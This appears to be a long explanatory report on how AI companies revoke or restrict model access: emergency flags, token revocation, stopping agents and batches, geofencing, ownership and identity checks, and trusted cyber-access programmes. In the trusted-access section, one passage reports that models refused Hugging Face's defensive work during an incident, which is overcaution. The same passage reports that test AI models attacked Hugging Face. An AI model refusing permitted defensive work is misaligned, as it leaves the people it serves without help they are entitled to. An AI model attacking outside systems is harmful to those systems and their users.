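A maximum age for stored rules would limit how long a server could keep using outdated ones. Meta's phone apps have an optional setting, off by default, that makes an app fetch new settings before starting if its stored ones are too old. An AI company could have its servers refuse code execution whenever their rules are more than five minutes old. A server that lost contact just before a new restriction would then offer the tool for at most five more minutes. However, any failure of the rule system lasting longer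 than that would make the tool unavailable to everyone. That risk seems reasonable for the few capabilities that could do serious harm, but not for most others.

### Emergency switches and neglected flags

A release flag is temporary. The product team that owns it should delete it, along with the old code, once everyone has the new feature. An emergency switch may sit unused for years and then has to work the first time, so it needs an owner who will still be there. It also needs tighter control over who can change it. At Meta, nearly every engineer who writes code also changes live settings. That may be fine for changing the colour of a button, but an engineer tidying up old rules could easily lift a restriction on a dangerous tool without knowing why it was imposed.

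Emergency changes also need a faster route. Airbnb's normal changes go through review, automated checks and a gradual rollout, but staff can make emergency changes through a separate web portal that can bypass the usual pipeline and keeps a record for later review. Automated tests take time and sometimes reject harmless changes. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change that has to pass six unreliable tests, one of them much worse than the rest, passes them all only 23% of the time. Skipping the tests is also risky. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* observes that settings often go untested even though staff may have to change them under pressure, and that one bad firewall rule can lock people out of their own system.

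This is why it is important to test the switch itself beforehand, at the scale the company would use. Meta built its emergency push after a mistake in 2016 hid all comments in one of its apps. Engineers corrected the setting on the servers quickly, but most phones took more than a day to pick up the correction. The new system had a safeguard that made an app treat its storage as corrupted, and return all settings to their default values, if the phone had received too many emergency settings. This caused no trouble for years, but in 2021 Meta ran larger drills that switched off many features at once, and apps on many phones wrongly treated their storage as corrupted. Testing one setting at a time would not have revealed this problem.

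The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it reused an old flag. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag to activate the new code. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

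On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

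Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but orders kept arriving with the flag set, so those servers began running Power Peg too. An AI company that runs its models on several groups of servers could make the same mistake if one group had older software in which a flag still had its former meaning. Never reusing a flag's name, and deleting the old code behind it, would prevent this.

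Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to the SEC's announcement (2013). The SEC also faulted the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight's technicians were still looking for the cause while the orders went out.

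## Cancelling keys, sessions and work already under way

Even when a new rule reaches every server within seconds, some of the people it targets can still have access. One user may have signed in this morning with a permission that hasn't expired, and another may have submitted a batch of 10,000 prompts that the host is still processing. These cases correspond to the last two terms in the sum for time to restrict, expiry of old permissions and work in progress.

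### What the server checks

An API key is normally a random string that contains no information about its owner, so the server looks it up in the host's records on every request. Once the host cancels the key in those records, the next request fails. The lookup can also detect other changes. According to Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch*, a request made with a key for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, returns an error if the person who created the key has left the organisation.

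A *signed token* saves this lookup. When a user signs in, a system called the issuer records the account, its permissions and an expiry time in the token, and adds a cryptographic signature that servers can check but outsiders cannot forge. (AI developers also call fragments of text "tokens", but here the word always means a credential.) Any server can then verify the token on its own, but it won't find out if the company has closed the account since. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Azure DevOps, a service for programmers, the service could take up to an hour to react when a user's account was deleted, because it waited for the user's token to expire.

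Apps usually also hold a *refresh token*, a longer-lasting credential that they exchange with the issuer for new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token stops these renewals but leaves the current access token working.

An AI company can avoid part of the problem by keeping permissions out of the token. If the token only identifies the account, and the server checks a flag on every request to see which models that account may use, the company can cut off the account's access to a model as soon as the updated flag reaches the server. If the token lists the permitted models, a change to that list affects only tokens issued afterwards.

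### How long old tokens last

Suppose an issuer hands out tokens at an even rate, each valid for the same time, and then stops. The share still valid after a given delay is:

```
share still valid = 1 - (time since revocation / token lifetime)
```

With 60-minute tokens and a cut-off at noon, half still work at 12:30, a quarter still work at 12:45, and the last one expires at 1:00. With 5-minute tokens, half expire within two and a half minutes and the rest by 12:05.

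Real sign-ins are less evenly spread. If a company's staff all sign in at 9:00 and the host cuts them off at 9:05, nearly every 60-minute token has 55 minutes left. An attacker who expects to be cut off can also renew often to keep a nearly new token. For deliberate misuse, a host should therefore plan for the token's full lifetime rather than the average time remaining.

Short token lifetimes require more renewals, which makes the service more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer fails for five minutes, all users with 5-minute tokens are locked out by the end of the failure, compared with about one in 12 users with 60-minute tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risks, according to the *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system.

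Alternatively, servers can check each token with the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out a standard way to do this for OAuth, a widely used system for granting apps limited access to accounts. The server sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active. Servers may store the reply to save time, but a cancelled token can then keep working until the stored reply expires. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services could store no replies and accept the extra traffic.

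A third option is a revocation list, which servers download and check themselves. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), a standard nearing publication, gives each token a numbered position in a row of bits. The issuer cancels a token by changing its bit. For a million tokens with 1% cancelled, the compressed bit list is 13.7 KB, compared with about 158 KB for a simple list of the cancelled tokens' ID numbers. Even with half the tokens cancelled, the compressed bit list is only about 122 KB.

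For a service with a million active users, each sending one request a minute, the options compare roughly as follows. The last row assumes 1,000 servers that each download the list once a minute.

| Arrangement | Longest wait after revocation | Calls to the issuer per second |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every request | Until the next request | 16,667 |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 3,333 |
| 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 278 |
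| 60-minute tokens and a revocation list | About 1 minute | 295 |

The list takes more work than it appears to, because the issuer has to record which position belongs to which customer, and every server has to fetch and apply the list. An AI company can probably handle a lookup on every request anyway, as with flag checks. Signed tokens make more sense where a server is far from the company's records or belongs to someone else.

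### Standards for cancelling tokens early

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how an app can tell an issuer that it no longer needs a token, for instance when the user logs out. The standard requires issuers to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. An app can cancel only its own tokens, so the standard is of little use to a security team that wants to end a suspicious user's access everywhere.

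*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a command for that job. A security tool names a user, and the issuer must cancel all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in. The proposal again only recommends cancelling access tokens. The issuer's success reply means that revocation has begun, so some tokens may still work when it arrives. An incident team that took this reply as confirmation could declare a user removed too early. Issuers can choose to send a second message once they have finished.

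When an issuer cancels a token, the services that accept it still need to be notified. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has approved three specifications for sending these notices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. One of them, the Shared Signals Framework, covers how systems send security messages to each other. Another, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines messages about sessions, including one for a revoked session and one for a change to the facts in a token, such as the user's role.

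The second kind of message is useful for selective revocation because it could let a company take one model away from users without signing them out. Messages can also include both when access was revoked and when the sender issued the message, which would help a company measure its own delays. But messages work only if the receiving service acts on them. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) does not require products to support every use it describes, so a company should check that its partners' systems handle revoked sessions.

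### Microsoft's published delays

Microsoft runs a system based on this approach. It became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Services such as Exchange Online, which handles email, subscribe to security events from Entra. If an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies Exchange. When the user's email app next presents its token, Exchange refuses it, even though it hasn't expired, and sends the app back to Entra, which asks the user to sign in again.

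Microsoft publishes how long different changes can take:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| User moves outside the allowed internet addresses | None |
| Administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions | Up to 15 minutes |
| Administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to a day, or two hours in some cases |
| Administrator re-enables an account just after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams, 35 to 40 for Exchange |

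The system can therefore remove one person quickly, but it is slow to apply a new rule to a group, which an AI company would often need to do. Administrators can avoid this delay by revoking each affected user's sessions. The delay in re-enabling accounts also means that people blocked by mistake stay blocked for longer.

Enforcement isn't instant for guest accounts or country-based rules, and apps need an update to handle the refusal.

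Because Microsoft relies on these messages, it lets tokens in such sessions last up to 28 hours. It argues that this makes apps more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a message never arrived and nothing else stopped a stolen token, it could work for more than a day instead of the normal 60 to 90 minutes. AI companies that copy this design should probably keep the shorter lifetime in case a message fails to arrive.

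### Stopping work that has already started

AI services have a lot of long-running work that may continue after the host cancels a credential. How abruptly to stop it depends on the reason. A customer who has lost access over a contract dispute can reasonably have a few minutes to finish, but one who is using the model to attack a hospital can't. For less urgent cases, a sensible division would be:

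| Work | Stop at once | Let finish | Clean up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed answer | New answers | The current answer, up to a time limit | Partial text |
| Batch job | Prompts still waiting | Prompts already running | Results files |
| Agent | New tasks | The current step, or its reversal | Half-made changes and sub-agents |
| Stored agent credentials | Any new use | Calls needed for the current step | Access at the outside services |
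| Fine-tuned version | New requests and training | Answers already running | Deployments and stored copies |

**Streamed answers.** If a server checks the key only before an answer begins, a ten-minute answer could continue for nearly ten minutes after the key is cancelled. Rechecking every five seconds would reduce this to about five seconds but add 120 lookups for that answer. The host could instead send a stop message to the model server. The message must stop the model as well as close the user's connection, or the finished answer might still appear in the user's chat history.

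**Batch jobs.** Anthropic's customers can cancel a batch at any time before processing ends, but the system may first complete requests it cannot interrupt, which may be all the remaining ones. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, a batch there can spend up to 10 minutes "cancelling", after which any partial results are available in an output file. A company that withdraws a model because its answers are dangerous therefore has to block access to these files too.

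The host shouldn't rely on customers to cancel their own batches. If Anthropic has disabled an organisation for trust and safety reasons, the cancel command can return an error to that effect, so a banned customer may be unable to stop a job it submitted earlier. Anthropic would then have to cancel the job.

**Agents.** An AI agent works through a long task by calling a model repeatedly and using tools between calls. Cancelling its key stops the next call to the model, but scripts that the agent has already started can keep running. Stopping an agent partway through a change can also do damage. If it has deleted 400 appointments from a clinic's old calendar but not yet added them to the new one, an immediate stop could lose them. A two-minute grace period, in which the agent may finish or undo that change but start nothing else, would often prevent this. If the agent itself is the danger,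 the host should stop it at once and leave the repairs to people or ordinary software.

Agents can also create sub-agents with their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which revoking an agent's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it. The system sends the revocation to the organisations the agent deals with. An organisation that doesn't receive the revocation stops accepting the credential when it expires, so the expiry time again limits the delay. The principle is good, but the system still needs testing. It would also let contracts require a notice period before revocation takes effect, which could be harmful in an emergency.

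Blycha and colleagues also point out that, under common law, a business may still be bound by a deal its agent makes after revocation if the other party had no notice of the revocation. The clean-up should therefore include notifying the agent's counterparties of the revocation.

**Stored agent credentials.** Users often give an agent access to their email, calendar or code. Withdrawing the model doesn't cancel that access, and anyone who has copied the credentials can use them without the model. The host can immediately stop its own agents from using them, but only the outside service can make them invalid. The method described by Lodderstedt and colleagues fits well here, because the AI company's app holds the token and asks the outside service to cancel it. If the service replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the company must assume that the token still exists and try again later.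 Users generally have to change any passwords and API keys they pasted in themselves. In a short suspension with no sign of theft, locking the credentials is better than cancelling them, because users then don't have to reconnect every account afterwards.

**Fine-tuned versions.** Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model and give the result its own name. A rule that blocks the original model by name could miss a version called "clinic-summaries-3". The host should record which model each version came from and apply restrictions to all of a model's descendants. It should also stop training jobs that would produce new ones. Taking the original offline disables versions stored as a small set of changes to it, but not those stored as complete copies. The host should take a withdrawn version out of service but not delete it straight away, because the restriction may be temporary and the customer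 may be unable to recreate the version.

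## Restricting by who the user is and where they are

All of these methods work only if the host already knows whom to cut off. For example, a host can't cancel the keys of every customer with a Russian parent company unless it has a record of who owns its customers. Some attributes are in its records from the day an account opens, but others take days or weeks to establish, which is too long in an emergency.

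| Attribute | Main evidence | Common mistake | Usable in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The host's own records | Treating an account as a person | Yes |
| Organisation | Email domain, contract, business registration | Missing a firm's other accounts | Yes, for known customers |
| Corporate ownership | Company registers, customers' declarations | Missing indirect or recent owners | Only if checked beforehand |
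| Verified profession | Certificates, published work, references | Trusting skilled people with bad intentions | Only if checked beforehand |
| Nationality | Passport or similar document | Excluding people who lack the right document | Slowly, and for individuals only |
| Location | Internet address, payment card, phone | Misplacing travellers and people who hide their location | Yes, roughly |

### Accounts and organisations

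The host always knows which account sent a request and can act at once. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

A banned person may open a second account or borrow a friend's. Anthropic's policy forbids both, and also forbids customers from giving access to anyone the company has banned, but the company still has to detect violations. A host can look for accounts that share a payment card, a device or an internet address, but this can also link strangers, such as students on the same university network.

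For business customers, the host usually has more evidence of identity, such as a contract and a company email domain. However, an "organisation" in the host's software may not match a legal company. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a firm's Claude account and its account for Claude Console, where developers manage their API use, count as separate organisations, and approval for special access in one doesn't carry over to the other. This is sensible when granting access, but a ban needs to reach all of a firm's accounts, ideally including any that staff opened with personal addresses. The host should link these accounts in its records before it needs to ban a firm.

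### One unit inside a ministry

In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of a customer rather than the whole. On August 6 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

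Microsoft did this by disabling specific subscriptions, the accounts through which a customer buys cloud services. Smith said that the company had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. So a host can sometimes identify part of an organisation from billing and usage data alone. Cutting off only that part is easier if it has its own subscriptions. If the unit had shared one with a military hospital, Microsoft would have had to cut off both or get the ministry to separate them first.

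The restriction was well targeted, but it came 50 days after the Guardian's article. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, so the storage ban came too late to affect much of the storage that had prompted it. Faster software would have made almost no difference, since Microsoft spent nearly all the time finding out what the customer was doing and deciding how to respond.

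### Corporate ownership

A company barred from using a model in its home country may still get access through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from China and other restricted regions were doing this to keep using its services. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred organisations subject to control from those regions, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

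Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Governments such as China's can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. These companies could also use Claude's answers to train competing models. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* describes the rule as the first of its kind from a major US AI company. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

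In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to bar employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. A comparison in Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the rule was already in place and that the lists of supported countries from May and November were identical. Anthropic had announced the policy update on October 8, effective November 12, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules. The regional policy covers entities incorporated or based in an unsupported region, and entities majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

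Meduza interprets the restrictions to mean that a programmer in Berlin may not use Claude if her employer is registered in Moscow, but a Russian who lives in Berlin and works for a German firm may use it.

Indirect ownership can be hard to work out. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software firm in Ireland. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 42% of the Irish firm, which is under the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the Irish firm. The US Treasury traces ownership one link at a time like this when it applies sanctions. Anthropic's rule also covers control, so it presumably bars the Irish firm, but screening software that only multiplied percentages would let the firm through.

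Evidence about who owns a customer is patchy, because hosts depend on company registers and on what customers tell them, and some registers are out of date or closed to the public. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their true owners. A takeover can also change a customer's owner overnight. A host couldn't investigate who owns all its customers in an afternoon, but it could check the largest ones in advance and repeat the check every year. It would also need to decide beforehand what to do about customers whose owners it doesn't know.

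### Nationality

A contractor, Persona Identities, runs the identity check that Anthropic began introducing in April 2026. The check requires a physical document, so photocopies and driving licences stored on a phone don't count. It gives good evidence that the person holding the phone is the person in the photo, but whether it establishes nationality depends on the document.

Even a passport may not show whether someone is a "foreign person" under US export rules, because the term excludes permanent residents and people with asylum, whatever passport they hold. Requiring a US passport in June would have wrongly excluded nearly 13 million permanent residents, as well as the roughly half of Americans who have no passport. Accepting green cards and birth certificates would reduce these errors but give staff more kinds of document to check.

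Even in an emergency, a host could check individuals this way, but business customers are harder to check. Greenberg Traurig warns that export rules can also apply when a customer's own software, such as an internal tool or an autonomous agent, sends foreign employees' requests to a restricted model. The customer has to work out which of its tools call the model and who uses them.

Nationality also gets confused with location. Anthropic's published regional policy doesn't bar anyone for having a Chinese or Russian passport. In October, though, Meduza reported that Claude users said the company had banned their accounts after identity checks showed Russian passports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people with Chinese passports kept their access, while one said that Anthropic approved the account on October 31, then reviewed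 it again on November 12 and closed it.

These reports come from users, and Anthropic had released no totals by November 12. The company may have closed some accounts for reselling access or because of where people logged in. If it treated passports as evidence of where people live, it would have wrongly excluded emigrants, such as a Chinese engineer in Toronto. A recent utility bill would be better evidence.

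### Location and geofencing

*Geofencing* means applying a rule according to where the user is. The easiest evidence to get is the internet (IP) address, which comes with every request. Companies such as MaxMind sell databases that match addresses to places. MaxMind has reported that its database is 99.8% accurate for countries, but only about 80% for US states and 66% for US cities, even when anything within 50 kilometres of the city counts as correct. *IP Geolocation Databases* (Poese, Uhlig and colleagues, 2011) compared several databases with the real locations of a large European internet provider's addresses and concluded that they could be trusted for countries but not for cities. MaxMind's more recent figures show the same pattern.

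Restricting a model in one country is therefore fairly easy, but restricting it in one US state is much harder. This difference may soon matter, because in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI could respond by changing ChatGPT nationwide or by using location-based restrictions to tailor it for Florida. At 80% accuracy, a rule based only on IP addresses would miss about one in five Floridians and wrongly restrict some people in neighbouring Georgia. GPS positions from phones would be far more accurate, but users can refuse to share them.

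When a host restricts a whole country, deliberate evasion probably matters more than database errors. Suppose 10,000 of the host's users are in that country. At 99.8% accuracy, the database places 20 of them elsewhere. If 5% use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country, the rule misses another 500.

An IP address can also give the wrong location when the user isn't trying to hide it. Some companies send all their employees' traffic through headquarters, and a phone abroad may still use an address from its home country. API requests are the worst case, because the address usually belongs to the customer's server, which may be in Virginia but serve people in 40 countries.

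Hosts can also use aIP-independent signals such as a user's payment card, app store region and phone country code. Anthropic publishes a list of supported billing locations for payment cards, and people in unsupported regions may not find the Claude app in their phone's app store, according to Anthropic's help pages. These signals measure different things, so the best one depends on the reason for the restriction. A Norwegian student spending a term in Spain might have a Spanish IP address but a Norwegian bank card, phone number and app store. The IP address is the best guide if a Norwegian court has banned a feature for people in Norway, while the card is the best guide if criminals are using stolen Norwegian cards.

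Requiring two signals to agree makes evasion harder but blocks more people by mistake. If each signal is independently wrong for 3% of legitimate users, requiring both to be right will block 5.9% of those users. Hosts can also refuse traffic from known VPN addresses, but this will annoy companies that use VPNs for security. Location checks don't deal very well with people who borrow accounts or buy access through unauthorised resellers.

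Cloud regions are a poor substitute for any of these signals, because the customer often chooses which region, or group of data centres, processes its requests. If a host closed its Frankfurt region, Germans could still use the model through Dublin, while a Brazilian firm that had chosen Frankfurt would be cut off. Closing a region makes sense when its data centres have a fault or when processing data there raises a legal problem.

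### Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023

OpenAI used geofencing in an early dispute with a regulator. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered refunds to subscribers. It restored the service on April 28, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

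ChatGPT stayed available outside Italy, so the block was much narrower than a shutdown, but some people in Italy got around it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Internet searches and data from Tor, a network that hides users' locations, showed that Italians were turning to tools that bypass blocks.

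This was acceptable in a privacy dispute, where OpenAI mainly had to show that it was no longer offering the service in Italy. It would be much less acceptable if the model were helping people make weapons, because the most determined users would be the most likely to get around the block.

### What a 95% accurate check does to a million users

Suppose a host has 1,000,000 users and wants to block 1% of them, perhaps because they work for barred companies. Its check catches 95% of those users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

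| | Blocked | Keep access |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 targets | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 others | 19,800 | 970,200 |

About two-thirds of the people the check blocks are not its targets. To block fewer innocent users than targets, the host would have to wrongly flag less than about 0.96% of innocent users.

The same check works much better when the targeted group is large. If 20% of users were targets, it would block 190,000 of them and 16,000 other users.

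A second check can restore access to most of the people blocked by mistake. The host could block all 29,300 flagged users at once, and then invite them to prove who they are. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it will readmit 19,404 of the 19,800 people blocked by mistake, leaving 396. It will also readmit 475 targets, raising the number with access from 500 to 975. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, since somebody with a convincing false identity may pass both checks. A second check still seems worthwhile for most restrictions. For a capability that could kill many people, the host might prefer to keep all flagged users blocked until staff have reviewed each case.

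### Trusted access to cyber capabilities

In *trusted access* programmes, the host vets users and gives approved users access to capabilities that it withholds from the public. The largest are for cybersecurity, where the same request may come from someone protecting a system or someone attacking it.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that only about 40 organisations were getting access at that point, whereas OpenAI planned to verify a much broader group of defenders. Glasswing was meant to give organisations that secure critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In August,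 Anthropic was still working with the US government to expand the project to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

The company's Cyber Verification Program is open to more people. Since October it has had three tiers, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
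|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews every Specialized application in collaboration with the US government.

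The Red Team tier shows what it takes to verify a profession. A security testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks provide decent evidence that a tester is competent and has a real employer, but much weaker evidence that the tester won't misuse the model. This is one reason why Anthropic requires data retention, with some exceptions, and prohibits extortion and physical damage in every tier.

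In Claude Console, an approved firm gets the extra capabilities only in the *workspaces* an administrator assigns them to, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. Workspaces separate groups of people and projects within the firm. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw this access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but the firm can still use the generally available models. Google Cloud says its customers similarly have to accept extra safety terms once for each project before turning on the most advanced models from other companies.

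The program also has an automatic cut-off. If a firm in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. This is quick and hard to dispute, but it cuts off more people than necessary. Adding a 76th person to the Red Team tier cuts off the other 75 too, although refusing only the 76th would enforce the same limit.

### How OpenAI gates Astra

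OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The Blue tier is for defensive work and is open to individuals. The Red tier is for advanced security testing, and individuals currently can't apply for it.

The gap between them can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers could use, completed 95.0%. Blue's low score is consistent with its purpose, which was to stop safeguards from interrupting more routine defensive work. But OpenAI's vetting for Red matters far more than its vetting for Blue for preventing serious attacks.

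Astra was the first model that OpenAI planned to release after rating its cyber abilities "critical", the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help under the right conditions. At first only a small group of testers, including the US government, would get its full cyber abilities, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI said it would widen access through Blue once it was confident in the model. By late November, Blue alone still didn't unlock them:

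| Model | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

As an exception, Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra.

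After approval, the customer's administrator still has to enable Daybreak for a project or a group of users, and it also has to be on for the individual request. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also tells customers to check that their IP address is on an approved list. A stolen key is therefore less useful to someone outside the customer's network. OpenAI could in principle withdraw access at any of these levels, for example by turning off Red for one project while the customer's other projects keep it.

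### Keeping vetted users online

A list of vetted users is also useful when the host has to withdraw a model from everyone else. In the flag software described earlier, this takes two lines, one that allows organisations on the list and one that refuses by default. The host can make this change quickly because it has already done the slow work of deciding who belongs on the list. Anthropic used such a list to bring back Mythos 5 in June.

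Organizations that wait until an emergency to apply could get access too late, since even a two-day review is too slow for a company under attack. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, and it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Prior approval might have helped, though Anthropic warns that its safeguards can still block some permitted work.

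Lists of customers approved for cybersecurity work leave out some of those who most need a model. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise patients' letters has no reason to apply for permission to write exploits. If a host wants such customers to keep their service in an emergency, it needs a second list based on how much harm an interruption would do. The list should record which models each customer depends on, whether a weaker one would be good enough, and whom to phone at night. Compiling this list would probably take a few weeks for a few hundred customers and be much less trouble than improvising in an emergency.

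Vetting users doesn't help if the model itself is malfunctioning, because the model may be just as dangerous for a hospital as for anyone else. Attackers may also break into approved accounts. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to sign in with hardware security keys, which are small physical devices. Anthropic requires firms in its Defense tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will no longer allow them to use static or long-lived keys in that tier. A stolen key does less harm if it expires within days, though seven days is still a long time for a serious attack.

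During an emergency, a host could also keep some service going without vetting every user by closing direct access to a model and leaving up tools that use it for a limited task, provided the problem wasn't in the tools themselves. In August, for example, Anthropic began letting business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Users never talk to Mythos directly and can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access.

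### Objections to identity checks

Many people dislike sending their passport to an AI company. When Anthropic introduced its checks, some users worried that it would store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on the data, that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that its own staff look at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

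Using a contractor doesn't remove the risk of a leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. A safer approach would be to keep only the result, such as "US citizen, checked on May 3", and delete the images once the appeal period ends.

Users may also worry about governments. Anthropic says it will share identity data in response to valid legal demands, so a journalist or dissident may reasonably fear that the authorities could connect their name to a conversation. Companies can reduce this harm by asking for identity documents only when someone wants a dangerous capability, and letting people use ordinary features under a pseudonym. They will then know less about most of their users if a government later orders a restriction by nationality. I think that is acceptable for everyday chat, but not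 for tools that can break into power grids.

Some people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have only digital or temporary paper documents, which Anthropic doesn't accept. Employers could vouch for people at work, much as administrators already choose who joins a workspace.

Nationality checks also raise concerns about discrimination, because they exclude people for their citizenship and not for anything they have done. When there is an order, companies can reply that they have to obey export controls. That defence is weaker for restrictions they choose themselves. Anthropic justified its ownership rule by arguing that some governments can compel companies to cooperate. This argument is fairly convincing for a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned firm, but much less so for a Chinese student in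 Canada.

Customers who sort their own staff by nationality may also break the law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US Justice Department finding that it had discriminated against non-citizens while trying to follow export rules. Among other things, it had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work. An employer can avoid that mistake by keeping export checks separate from hiring and accepting any document that proves the relevant status.

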